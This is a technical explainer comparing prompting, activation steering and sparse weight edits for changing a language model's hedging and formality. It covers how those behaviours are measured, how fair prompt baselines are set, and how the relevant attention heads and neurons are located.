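# Sparse circuit edits for steering language models, compared with prompting

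## Prompts, steering vectors and sparse edits explained

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. People who deploy one often want to change its manner without changing its knowledge, for example to make it hedge less or write more formally. Most of them use prompting, which means putting instructions in the text the model reads. A newer alternative, the sparse circuit edit, changes a small set of the model's internal parts so that the new manner appears without anyone asking for it. A circuit is a set of parts, with their connections, that together produce a behaviour. Like prompting, activation steering leaves the stored model unchanged, but it directly alters the intermediate results while the model runs.

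Suppose a hospital runs a model that answers medical questions, and nearly every sentence it writes contains "may" or "it is possible that". The staff want it to hedge less. Hedging here means wording that signals uncertainty or limits commitment, whether or not the model is uncertain.

### Three ways to remove a hedge

The easiest method to try is putting an instruction before every question, such as "Answer directly, and qualify a claim only where the evidence is mixed." The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software then picks one, appends it, and repeats the process. The instruction adds about fifteen tokens to each request, and these shift the probabilities of everything that follows. The model itself doesn't change, so the hedging returns when the instruction is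 removed. Worked examples of blunt answers can accompany or replace the instruction, which is called few-shot prompting.

Steering requires a look inside. The model turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a thousand or more numbers, and sends it up through a stack of layers. No layer replaces the vector. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result, so every token carries a running sum, the residual stream. For layer $l$,

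$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)},$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $m$ is what its MLP adds (the multilayer perceptron, the feed-forward half of the layer). After the last layer the model converts the final vector into next-token probabilities. Since everything in the stream arrives by addition, an engineer can add something too.

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, did this with hedging. They had a larger model score how much doubt each answer expressed, then collected the questions with the most hedged and the least hedged answers. For each group, they averaged the residual stream at the question's last token. They subtracted the second average from the first and scaled the result to length 1 to get the steering vector $r$. While the model writes, the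 software replaces the residual stream $h$ with $h + \alpha r$ at every token in the chosen layers. A positive $\alpha$ made three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters hedge more, and a negative $\alpha$ made them hedge less, although Qwen2.5 changed much less than Llama 3.1 or Mistral at the same strength.

Those were short trivia answers, and a paragraph on drug interactions is a different kind of text, so the result is only encouraging for the hospital. Subtracting the vector everywhere also removes hedges that carry some information, along with the needless ones. In Llama 3.1, before any steering, the doubt in the wording correlated weakly (0.34) with the model's actual uncertainty, which Ji and colleagues measured by how far its sampled answers disagreed in meaning. Wrong answers also carried more hedges than right ones.

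A sparse edit changes the parts that write to the stream. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. For example, in "Is ibuprofen safe with warfarin?" a head could carry information about ibuprofen to the question mark. An MLP neuron works on one token at a time. It computes a single number from the current stream, multiplies its own fixed direction by that number, and adds the result to the stream. The numbers the network computes are called activations, and they are new for every token. The fixed numbers used in the computation are called weights, which are set during training and stay the same from one request to the next.

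An editor can set a head's output weights to zero, which removes the head, or can double or halve the direction that a neuron adds. A finer tool is the rank-one edit, which adds the product of two vectors to a weight matrix:

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, u k^{\top}.$$

For an input $x$, the component's output then shifts by $\lambda (k^{\top} x)\, u$. The shift is always along $u$, and its size depends on how well $x$ matches $k$, scaled by $\lambda$.

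The effect of editing a neuron's direction depends on the neuron's activation, while a fixed steering vector applies equally to every prompt. For example, a hypothetical neuron whose direction pushes toward hedged wording might have an activation of 3 on a question about drug interactions and 0 on a question about visiting hours. Halving its direction reduces the push on the first question from 3 units to 1.5, while the neuron's contribution to the second stays at zero. A steering vector of strength 1.5 subtracts 1.5 units from both. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), an account of pruning and editing a small model, describes an edit to a neuron's direction as a steering vector that the neuron's own activation switches on.

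All three methods work by changing activations. Prompting does this by adding tokens, editing by changing the weights, and steering by altering the activations directly. Only prompting works on a model accessed through a company's interface. Steering and editing need access to the model's internals, so most of the experiments use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

### From editing facts to editing manner

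The idea of changing behaviour with a small, targeted edit developed in work on how models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They scrambled the subject's name with noise, then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. Restoring the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject's name had an especially strong effect. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), applies a rank-one edit to one MLP matrix. The edit's input direction picks out "Space Needle", and its output direction makes the model answer "Paris".

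This method suits facts because each fact has a subject, whose name supplies the input direction. Hedging can occur in any sentence on any topic, so there is no equivalent name to use. Anyone editing a style such as hedging has to find both the direction and the parts of the model to edit some other way.

Two papers introduced different ways to find a steering direction. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a small classifier on the output of each attention head in LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones. They selected the 48 heads whose classifiers were most accurate and shifted their outputs in the truthful direction at every token. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) needed only a pair of prompts. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on, for example, "Love" and "Hate",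 subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, and adds a multiple of the difference to the residual stream. Adding a wedding vector at the most effective layer of GPT-2 XL raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%. Turner and colleagues wanted an alternative to prompting partly because they considered prompts unreliable. They also suspected that a model might be capable of some combinations, such as eloquent mathematical prose, that no prompt could make it produce.

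Steering can sometimes be turned into a weight edit with the same effect. Li and colleagues pointed out that however many heads the truthfulness method shifts, the shifts add up to one constant vector per layer. An engineer can store that vector in the layer's bias, a set of weights that the layer adds regardless of the input. Unlike the halved neuron, the resulting edit still acts on every token in the same way.

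Work in 2025 and 2026 joined the two lines of research by turning steering signals into edits of particular components. ThinkEdit (2025) edited weights to stop reasoning models from cutting their reasoning too short. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) converted steering vectors into rank-one edits on individual heads and neurons. *SWEET* (2026), a weight-editing method against spurious cues in reasoning problems, uses both as baselines. The work closest to a formality edit is *Steering at the Source* (2026), which traces persona and style to a few "Style Modulation Heads" in a single layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B). Steering those heads raised scores for the tested persona traits, though the most effective head varied by trait. Register is presumably related to persona but isn't the same thing, so the heads found for one may not work for the other.

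### What "sparse" counts

Something is sparse when most of it is zero or unchanged. Researchers in this area apply the word to several different things, so an edit can easily be sparse by one measure and not by another.

For a circuit edit the relevant count is components: how many heads and neurons does the edit touch? Some papers count individual weights instead, and the two counts can rank the same pair of edits in opposite order. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) contains a clean example. For GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the edit removes one attention head. For MedXpertQA, a set of medical exam questions, it doubles the directions of 21 neurons spread over eight layers. One component against 21, so the head removal looks far sparser. But a head's output matrix is large and a neuron's direction is a single column of numbers. Removing the head changes 262,144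 weights, and doubling the 21 neurons changes 21,504, about a twelfth as many. (Both edits target benchmarks. Neither has anything to do with hedging, in spite of the medical questions.)

*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) scores every weight by its size and by how much more active its input is when a prompt requests the unwanted behaviour than when a matched prompt requests the opposite. It then rescales the top-scoring weights within each attention and MLP matrix, so the edit changes only selected weights but affects components in every layer. ROME, by contrast, edits one matrix in one layer, but its rank-one change generally alters every entry of that matrix, and so the output direction of every neuron in the layer's MLP.

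Sparsity can also refer to the number of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features used. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units at a time, in the hope that each unit stands for something a person can name. An engineer who finds a unit for cautious wording can steer with that one feature. Doing so can still affect many components, because it adds the feature's direction to the residual stream, which every later layer reads.

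Last, "sparse" can describe the model before anyone edits it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code with most weights set to zero. In the sparsest case, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Such a model may have tidier circuits to edit. The models people use are dense, and they stay dense after an edit.

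A claim that an edit is "sparse" needs to specify whether the edit changes few components or few weights. Only the claim about components would justify the word "circuit", because it concerns where a behaviour resides. The claim about weights mostly concerns the size of the change.

### What people hope for, and why they doubt it

Most obviously, a weight edit could save compute. The hospital's instruction adds tokens to every request, whereas an edited model needs no extra tokens and takes the same compute to run as the original. A single sentence adds few tokens, so the saving matters more when the instruction is long or the model handles many requests.

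A more ambitious goal for sparse edits is to make their effects predictable. When an edit changes only a few components, researchers can at least investigate which inputs activate them, and so where the edit will act, whereas nobody can tell from an instruction which answers it will change. Some early evidence also suggests that editing selected components works better than editing all of them. When Li and colleagues shifted all the attention heads of LLaMA-7B, the model scored 35.4% on a measure of answers that were both true and informative. Shifting only selected heads raised the score to 42.3%, with each version tested at its own best strength.

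An edit might also last, because it is stored in the model's weights. It doesn't have to be repeated, and it isn't lost when a conversation outgrows the model's context. But it might not survive later training, which changes the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tests this with edits for refusal and brevity.

The most basic doubt is whether the behaviour depends on only a few components. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments, beginning in 2019, in which researchers removed attention heads to see what broke. The review finds both specialised heads and a great deal of redundancy. If two heads do the same job, removing either one does little, and a researcher who tests them singly will conclude that neither matters. Later components can also compensate for a missing one. Behaviours also differ in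 how many components they involve. In the edits of Sun and colleagues, refusal and truthfulness depended mostly on a few heads, whereas the length of a model's reasoning involved MLP neurons across many layers. Hedging could resemble either, since it has something in common with both truthfulness and wordiness.

Editing weights can also have side effects. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that a weight in an ordinary dense model can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. Changing it for one purpose may therefore affect others. Edits can also interfere with each other. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) applied ROME repeatedly to GPT-2 XL, and by the 25th edit the scores for retaining inserted facts and for protecting unrelated ones had both fallen to zero. ROME also collapsed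 on GPT-J-6B, but MEMIT, a successor that spreads each change over several layers, kept both scores at their maximum there. The collapse is therefore a problem with ROME rather than with weight editing in general. The result is still a difficulty for the sparse approach, because MEMIT spreads its changes out.

For the hospital, the most important objection to sparse edits would be that prompts already work well. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AXBENCH* that prompting beat every other steering method they tested on two Gemma models. In 2023, Li and colleagues raised LLaMA-7B's score for true and informative answers from 30.5% to 43.5% by shifting selected attention heads, but worked examples in the prompt raised it to 49.5%, and the two together reached 51.4%. LLaMA-7B was not trained to follow instructions, but current chat models are, so a plain request is now a stronger alternative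 to such edits than it was then.

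## Defining the behaviour and setting a fair prompt baseline

The hospital's staff know what they mean by "hedge less", but to compare an edit with a prompt they need a score. Researchers usually get one by counting hedge words or by having a second model rate each answer. For formality, they mostly use a classifier trained on sentences that people have rated or rewritten. Any of these scores can improve while the answers get worse.

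### Counting hedge words

A word list is the easiest way to measure hedging. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) uses 70 hedging phrases, including "might", "perhaps", "could" and "relatively". Some of these often aren't hedges. "Could" describes an ability in "She could walk by Tuesday", and "relatively" makes a comparison in "relatively common". In hospital text, even "may" can express permission, as in "You may eat before the scan."

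A longer list of hedging terms can still give a misleading count. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), a study of medical notes drafted by AI, merged two earlier lists into 536 terms. Three reviewers labelled 386 of them as adding doubt, 104 as neutral ("atypical", "conclusion") and 46 as adding certainty ("definitely", "always"). More than a quarter of the list therefore doesn't express doubt, and a raw count would go up if the model started writing "definitely" in every sentence.

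Carefully written rules can detect hedges well in familiar text. *How About Kind of Generating Hedges using End-to-End Neural Models?* (2023) cites an F1 score of 94.7 out of 100 for a rule-based hedge detector in dialogue, against 96.7 for the best trained classifier (F1 penalises both missed hedges and false alarms). But Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) that word-list methods don't account for context and transfer poorly between domains.

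Counting hedges also gives "almost certainly" and "I have no idea" the same weight. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a graded list instead. Models rate each expression up to 180 times in different sentences, and the list stores the spread of those ratings.

Counting hedge words from a list doesn't separate hedges about the model's own uncertainty from hedges about the world. "Ibuprofen may cause stomach bleeding" is accurate because most people who take ibuprofen don't bleed. If an edit deletes the "may", the sentence becomes false even though the hedge count improves.

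### Asking a judge model

A judge model reads the whole answer, so it can use context. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) replaced the earlier yes-or-no label with a graded score for how decisive an answer sounds. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) prompts the judge for a probability from 0 to 100 that the statement is true, given its hedging words.

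*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) compared LLM judges with people in two ways. The first used sixteen stock phrases to which survey respondents had already assigned probabilities. Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to the human medians, with 0.71 for "likely" (human median 0.70) and 0.33 for "probably not" (0.25). The second used 800 passages that Ghafouri and colleagues had collected from sources such as newspaper comments and Reddit arguments. These whole texts were harder to judge, and Gemini's scores correlated at 0.68 with the average human rating. GPT-5's correlated at only 0.55, so a stronger model isn't automatically a better judge. Human coders correlated at about 0.7 with their own average, which makes the best judge roughly as good as one more coder.

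The judge's instructions also affect what the score measures. Ji and colleagues gave their judge a few scored examples about which episode of a television series a character is promoted in. An answer that names one episode but contains three hedges gets 0.6 for decisiveness. An answer that offers two possible episodes without hedge words gets 0.5, and a refusal gets 0. The score therefore mixes hedging with vagueness and refusal. Refusals should be counted separately, because a model that merely stopped refusing would otherwise appear to hedge less.

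An evaluation can also be circular if a judge picks the examples that define an edit and a similar judge grades the result, since both might be responding to some property of the text other than the intended behaviour. Ji and colleagues tested for this by building a second steering vector without the judge. They selected answers by their similarity to stock phrases such as "I simply don't know", and the new vector still moved the judge's scores in the expected direction. Anyone editing a model for hedging should run a similar check, or have people rate a sample without knowing which version wrote it.

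### Measuring formality

The standard dataset for formality is GYAFC, introduced in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I introduce the GYAFC Dataset* (Rao and Tetreault, 2018). It pairs informal sentences from Yahoo Answers, a public question-and-answer forum, with formal rewrites. Rao and Tetreault found the informal sentences with a classifier trained on nearly 5,000 sentences that people had rated from -3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal). They drew the pairs from the entertainment and relationships sections, leaving out questions and sentences shorter than 5 words or longer than 25. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) uses the dataset in a typical way. It labels each output formal or informal using a classifier trained on GYAFC, with a cut-off of 0.5, and tests separately whether the meaning was preserved.

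"Formal" in these data mostly means "more formal than the original post". Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Casual as an Anchor*, ran a conventional classifier on about 100,000 sentences labelled formal, and it accepted 91.1% of them. They then had GPT-4o apply stricter criteria to a sample of 1,000, and only 98 passed. The original human raters also gave the formal rewrites an average of only 0.38 on a scale from -3 to 3. Correcting the spelling and removing "lol" is often enough for a rewrite to be labelled formal. Current chat models rarely write "lol", so a classifier like this would probably label nearly all their output formal, leaving little room to measure an edit's effect.

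The strict criteria also have problems. Yu and colleagues characterise formal text by passive constructions, nouns in place of verbs, and hedging phrases such as "it appears that". Under that definition, a hospital that wants less hedging and more formality has conflicting goals. The definition also looks too narrow, because "The committee rejected the appeal" is formal but has none of these features. I would not treat either 91.1% or 9.8% as the true share of formal sentences.

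A graded formality rating is safer than a yes-or-no label for judging an edit. The hedging score should appear beside it, because more phrases like "it appears that" can be mistaken for a gain in formality. Length should be reported too, since formal sentences average 13.8 words and informal ones 9.9 in the replacement dataset that Yu and colleagues built. The classifiers were trained on short sentences, so they have to score a long medical answer one sentence at a time.

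### Wording, uncertainty and calibration

Everything so far measures wording. People often use the same name for two other quantities. One is the model's internal uncertainty about the answer. The other is calibration, which is whether stated confidence matches accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the claims stated with 80% confidence are true.

The measure of internal uncertainty that Ji and colleagues used, disagreement in meaning among sampled answers, is called semantic entropy. For ten answers grouped by meaning, it is

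$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of group $c$. If all ten answers agree, $H$ is 0. If all ten differ, it is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, which is what Llama 3.1 scored when asked for the famous piece in the opera *The Tsar Sultan*. Asked for a third divided by a half, the same model answered 6 (the right answer is two-thirds), and its samples all fell into one group. Its entropy was 0, so it was certain and wrong. Resampling can't reveal an error like that. Only a check against the right answer can.

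The link between wording and internal uncertainty is also loose in models other than Llama 3.1. Liu and Cohan studied 13 models on 11 datasets and measured each model's average confidence when it used a given hedge. The confidence behind a hedge such as "I think" varied between tasks. The ranking of expressions by confidence was more stable, but in most models this was largely because sentences with no hedge ranked consistently. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between rankings on different tasks was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. A reader can therefore learn much more about a model's confidence from whether it hedges than from which hedge it uses. An edit that deletes every hedge removes the more reliable of these two signals.

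### Matching the hedge to the uncertainty

Ji and colleagues went on to use their steering vector to bring wording into line with entropy. For a question $x$ they set the steering strength to

$$\alpha(x) = \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{SU}(x) - \mathrm{VU}(x),\; 0,\; \alpha_{\max}\big),$$

where SU is semantic entropy divided by its maximum, VU is the doubt in the wording as scored by the judge, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and $\alpha_{\max}$. When the sampled answers scatter and the wording sounds sure, the software adds doubt in proportion to the gap. When the wording is already more doubtful than the samples, the strength is 0. The method can therefore add hedges but never remove one, and it acts only on answers that a detector has flagged as likely hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

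They tried it on four models and three sets of trivia questions. The averages, in percent of questions before and after, were:

| Model | Wrong and unhedged | All wrong answers | Correct | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
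| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

The headline result is a relative drop of about 30% in wrong, unhedged answers, but much of it came from refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, the drop was 10.1 points. Of these, 6.7 came from the model giving fewer wrong answers of any kind, mostly because it declined to answer, and only 3.4 came from wrong answers that now carried a hedge. Hedging accounted for more of the drop in Qwen2.5, at 8.5 of 13.5 points.

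One of their examples shows hedging gradually turning into refusal as the strength increases. Asked which third river bounds Manhattan, the model at first just named the Harlem River. At a strength of 0.70, it said it wasn't certain before naming the river, and at 1.4 it said it couldn't verify the name.

The experiment also included a control with random vectors of matching strength. On the NQ-Open question set, wrong unhedged answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with a random vector and to 26.2% with the real one, so the direction clearly matters there. On TriviaQA, they fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with a random vector and to 19.0% with the real one, so most of the benefit came from perturbing the model in any direction. The results tables don't compare steering with prompting, so we can't tell from them whether steering was needed.

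The method adds doubt to answers, whereas the hospital staff want fewer hedges. A reversed version would remove doubt where the wording is more doubtful than the samples. Ji and colleagues didn't test one, but they showed that the model's activations contain the signal it would need. Simple linear probes, reading the activations at the last token of the question, predicted both uncertainties well enough to replace the ten samples, with somewhat worse results (28.5% instead of 26.2% on NQ-Open). A weight edit can't sample ten answers, but it could in principle respond to activations like these.

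Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, give another reason to think that confidence and hedging are separable. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with its own earlier answer and asked for a confidence rating, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They built a steering vector from the 25 most confident and 25 least confident cases, all with correct answers. Adding the vector at the line break just after the answer raised the confidence rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect there was strongest at layers 21 to 25. At the colon just before the rating, it peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. They take this to mean that the model works out its confidence while answering, stores it after the answer and retrieves it when asked.

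To check whether the vector had captured cautious phrasing in the answers, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini search them for words like "maybe" and "probably". It found none, which isn't surprising in answers a few tokens long. The vector could still partly encode the rating phrases, some of which ("Unlikely", "Likely") are hedges in ordinary prose, although the main effects also appeared when the model gave a number instead.

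The stored signal contained more than the probabilities of the answer's words. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. The ratings were fairly well calibrated, with an average gap of 0.12 between confidence and accuracy. An edit that removes hedges could therefore leave this signal intact, but the study didn't test this. If the hospital edits its model, it should collect the model's confidence ratings before and after the edit.

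### What removing every hedge would do

Suppose the hospital's model answers 200 questions and gets 60 wrong. It hedges 80 of its answers, and 45 of those are wrong. Of the 120 it doesn't hedge, 15 are wrong. The table compares this model with three hypothetical edits, none of which changes the content of any answer.

| Version | Hedged answers | Unhedged answers | Unhedged errors | Error rate when unhedged |
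|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 120 | 15 | 12.5% |
| Every hedge removed | 0 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Hedges removed from the 35 correct answers only | 45 | 155 | 15 | 9.7% |
| Hedges removed from 30 correct and 5 wrong answers | 45 | 155 | 20 | 12.9% |

Removing every hedge quadruples the unhedged errors, from 15 to 60. Accuracy stays at 70%, so an ordinary accuracy benchmark would show no harm, and a count of hedges would make the edit look perfect. But a nurse who double-checked only the hedged answers would have caught 45 of the 60 errors before the edit and would catch none after it.

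The third row isn't achievable, because no edit has access to which answers are correct. A reasonable hope is something like the fourth row, where the edit removes 35 of the 80 hedges and the error rate among unhedged answers barely changes.

A better target than "fewer hedges" is to remove hedges from claims on which the model is internally confident and keep them elsewhere, without raising the error rate among unhedged claims above its original level. Long answers have to be assessed claim by claim, since a single paragraph can contain both a needless hedge and a vital one. Hedges that state a fact about the world, like the "may" in the ibuprofen sentence, should stay. This target is harder to hit than a lower word count and may need more components than a cruder edit.

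### A fair prompt baseline

The prompt has to target the same behaviour as the edit. Comparing a carefully tuned edit with "Do not hedge" would prove little, since that instruction targets the behaviour in the second row of the table. The hospital's original instruction, to qualify a claim only where the evidence is mixed, is closer. Liu and Cohan's system prompts are also useful examples. One specifies hedges that precisely convey the model's uncertainty, with at most one per sentence, and the other adds that the model is highly aware of its own confidence. Both also require very short answers. The hospital would have to drop that requirement, or the prompt would change answer length along with hedging.

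A fair comparison would try perhaps ten or twenty prompt wordings, because small changes in phrasing can change the result. Someone who wants prompting to do well would write them, and the comparison would report the spread of results as well as the best. It would also include a few-shot version. *TinyStyler* (2024), which tested formality, offers a template. It gave both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 16 examples per request, drawn from sentences that one classifier had rated as clear cases, and used a different classifier to score the output. For hedging, the examples should include some answers that rightly keep their hedge, because a model shown only blunt examples will learn to be blunt.

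Both methods should then use the same three separate sets of questions: one for finding components and drafting prompts, one for choosing the edit's strength and the best prompt, and one for a single final test. They should also get equal tuning effort, which is easy to overlook because tuning an edit feels like part of the method. Ji and colleagues set a different maximum strength for each of their four models, from 0.4 for Mistral to 4.0 for Llama 3.1 70B. If an edit gets forty trials per model, the prompt should get forty as well.

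The ability tests should be the same for the edited and prompted models, and should cover accuracy, refusals, length, preserved meaning, and an unrelated task such as arithmetic. The prompt must stay in place during these tests. Otherwise the arithmetic test would measure the side effects of the edit but not those of the prompt. The comparison should also include an unmodified model and a random edit of the same size, given how much the random vector achieved on TriviaQA.

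Finally, an edit with adjustable strength can remove more hedges at the risk of more unhedged errors, while a single prompt gives only one point on that trade-off. The fairest test uses a range of prompts from mild to strong and compares the two methods' unhedged errors when they remove the same number of hedges. It also needs more than 200 questions. If one method made 15 unhedged errors and the other made the same 15 plus five more, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

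## Finding the components that carry a behaviour

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads and 458,752 MLP neurons. Before the hospital can edit any of them, it has to find the ones that matter for hedging. The searches that need the least compute record activations and look for differences between hedged and direct answers. Those that need the most change a component and check whether the wording changes. Gradient methods fall in between because they estimate the effect of a change without making it.

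### Contrastive prompts

Most searches begin with pairs of prompts that differ only in the behaviour they ask for. For example, the same drug question might follow "Answer cautiously" in one prompt and "Answer directly" in the other. The engineer averages each component's activation over the cautious prompts and over the direct ones, then ranks the components by the difference between the two averages. This takes only one run through the model per prompt.

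The ranking can pick up differences other than hedging. A head that detects the word "cautiously" in the instruction will score high, but the hospital's model hedges without any such instruction. If the cautious answers are longer, components that track length will also score high. One remedy is to write a hedged and a blunt version of the same answer, of similar length, and feed both to the model after an identical question. This removes the instruction from the comparison, but the ranking still picks up components that merely respond to a hedge already in the text.

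### Linear probes, and why reading is not control

A linear probe is a simple classifier that works from a weighted sum of activations. To probe one head, an engineer records its output vector $o$ on labelled examples and fits a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w^{\top} o + b)$$

comes out near 1 for hedged text and near 0 for direct text. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues chose their truthfulness heads this way. Probing needs labels but no more runs of the model than contrastive averaging does.

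With so many heads, some will score well by luck. On 200 test examples, half of them hedged, a head with no information about hedging gets 50% right on average, but the best of 1,024 such heads would get about 61%. An engineer should therefore retest the top-scoring heads on new examples.

Even an accurate probe shows only that the head's output contains information about hedging. Suppose a head copies the previous word forward. Once the model has written "may", a probe on that head detects the hedge perfectly, but removing the head won't change that word. A head can also write information to the residual stream that no later component uses.

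Let $M$ be a score for the behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers "may" to a blunter word, and let $g$ be the gradient of $M$ with respect to the head's output. Adding a small multiple $\alpha w$ of the probe's direction $w$ to that output changes $M$ by about $\alpha\, g^{\top} w$. The probe's accuracy depends on how well $w$ separates the examples, not on $g$. If $g$ and $w$ are at right angles, the probe can be perfectly accurate even though a small push along $w$ barely changes $M$.

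Experiments have found both kinds of mismatch. Kadem and Zheng review work in which the heads with the highest attention weights were often not the most important to the model. Heads that attended strongly to neighbouring words were among the least important, while heads for rare words were very important despite lower average attention. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports a similar gap for neurons. Probes detected a language's structural properties more easily in deeper layers, but the interventions didn't isolate a small set of neurons whose alteration selectively disrupted those properties.

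A component can also control a behaviour without its output showing whether the behaviour is present. For example, a head might push every answer toward caution by the same amount. Its output wouldn't differ between hedged and direct examples, so neither a probe nor a contrastive average could find it, yet removing it would reduce hedging. This is a concern for the hospital because its model hedges nearly every sentence.

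### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation directly tests whether a component controls a behaviour. The engineer removes the component, runs the model on a set of questions and measures how much the behaviour changes. Testing every attention head in turn takes one evaluation per head, or 144 for BERT, an older and smaller model, and 1,024 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The simplest form of ablation sets the head's output to zero. But the head may never normally output zero, so a change in behaviour might come from giving later layers an unusual input. Mean ablation reduces this risk by replacing the head's output with its average over a dataset. Kadem and Zheng also describe a faster alternative that attaches a switch to every head and trains all the switches together, with a penalty for each one left on. This selects a set of heads at once but requires a training run.

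These tests need a random control, as steering does. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the same intervention to four heads whose attention links verbs to their subjects and to four random heads without that pattern, then compares the effects on the next word.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from another run. Suppose the model scores "may" 2 points above "causes" after "Answer cautiously. Ibuprofen", and 1 point below it after "Answer directly. Ibuprofen". An engineer reruns the cautious prompt but replaces one attention head's output with that head's output from the direct run. If "may" now scores only 0.5 points above "causes", patching that head has closed half of the 3-point difference between the runs. Meng and colleagues used a form of patching when they restored GPT-2 XL's internal states one at a time.

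Patching uses activations that the model really produces, so it avoids the problem with setting activations to zero, although a mixture of activations from two runs can still be unusual. The two prompts also have to line up token by token. The shares of the effect attributed to different heads needn't add up to 100%, because components interact.

Style is harder to patch than a single word because formality builds up over a whole answer. An engineer could use formal and informal versions of the same sentence, like those in GYAFC. The score $M$ would be the average log-probability per token that the model gives the formal version, minus that of the informal one. This score doesn't need a judge model, and it has a gradient.

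### Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients

Patching every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B would take 458,752 runs for each pair of prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the results instead. An edge is a connection through which a component $u$ supplies part of the input to a later component $v$. For each edge, EAP multiplies the change in $u$'s output between the two prompts by the gradient of $M$ with respect to $v$'s input. One backward pass, as used in training, computes these gradients for every component.

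EAP's estimate fails where the response is flat. Suppose $M$ rises in step with the signal along an edge until the signal reaches 1, and then stops rising. The signal is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the other. Replacing the 3 with 0 would lower $M$ by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

EAP-IG, the version with integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts:

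$$s(u \to v) = (a'_u - a_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left. \frac{\partial M}{\partial i_v} \right|_{\,e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')}$$

Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the original and the alternative prompt, and $i_v$ is $v$'s input. The embeddings $e$ and $e'$ are the vectors the model first turns the two prompts' tokens into. The score is the change in $u$'s output between the two prompts, multiplied by the behaviour's sensitivity to $v$'s input, averaged over $m$ steps as the model's input moves from the alternative prompt to the original.

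In the example, assume that the signal grows evenly along this path. With five steps, its values are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the score is $-3 \times 0.2 = -0.6$. With more steps, the score approaches the true value of $-1$.

The engineer keeps the edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, and treats their endpoints as candidates for editing. The scores are still estimates, because EAP-IG evaluates each edge separately and uses blended embeddings that don't correspond to any real text. A badly chosen pair of prompts distorts the scores, just as it distorts a contrastive average.

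Assuming 200 pairs of prompts, the approximate costs for Llama 3.1 8B are:

| Search | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Contrastive averages or probes | 400 |
| Ablating or patching every head | 205,000 |
| Patching every neuron | 92 million |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 1,400, of which 1,000 also need a backward pass |

A sensible search makes a shortlist with a method that needs little compute, then checks it with one that needs more. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) does this for a grammatical behaviour. It scores neurons with a gradient method on 400 examples to form a broad set of candidates, then tests them causally. The gradient method holds the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed, which makes the network locally linear and the estimate simpler.

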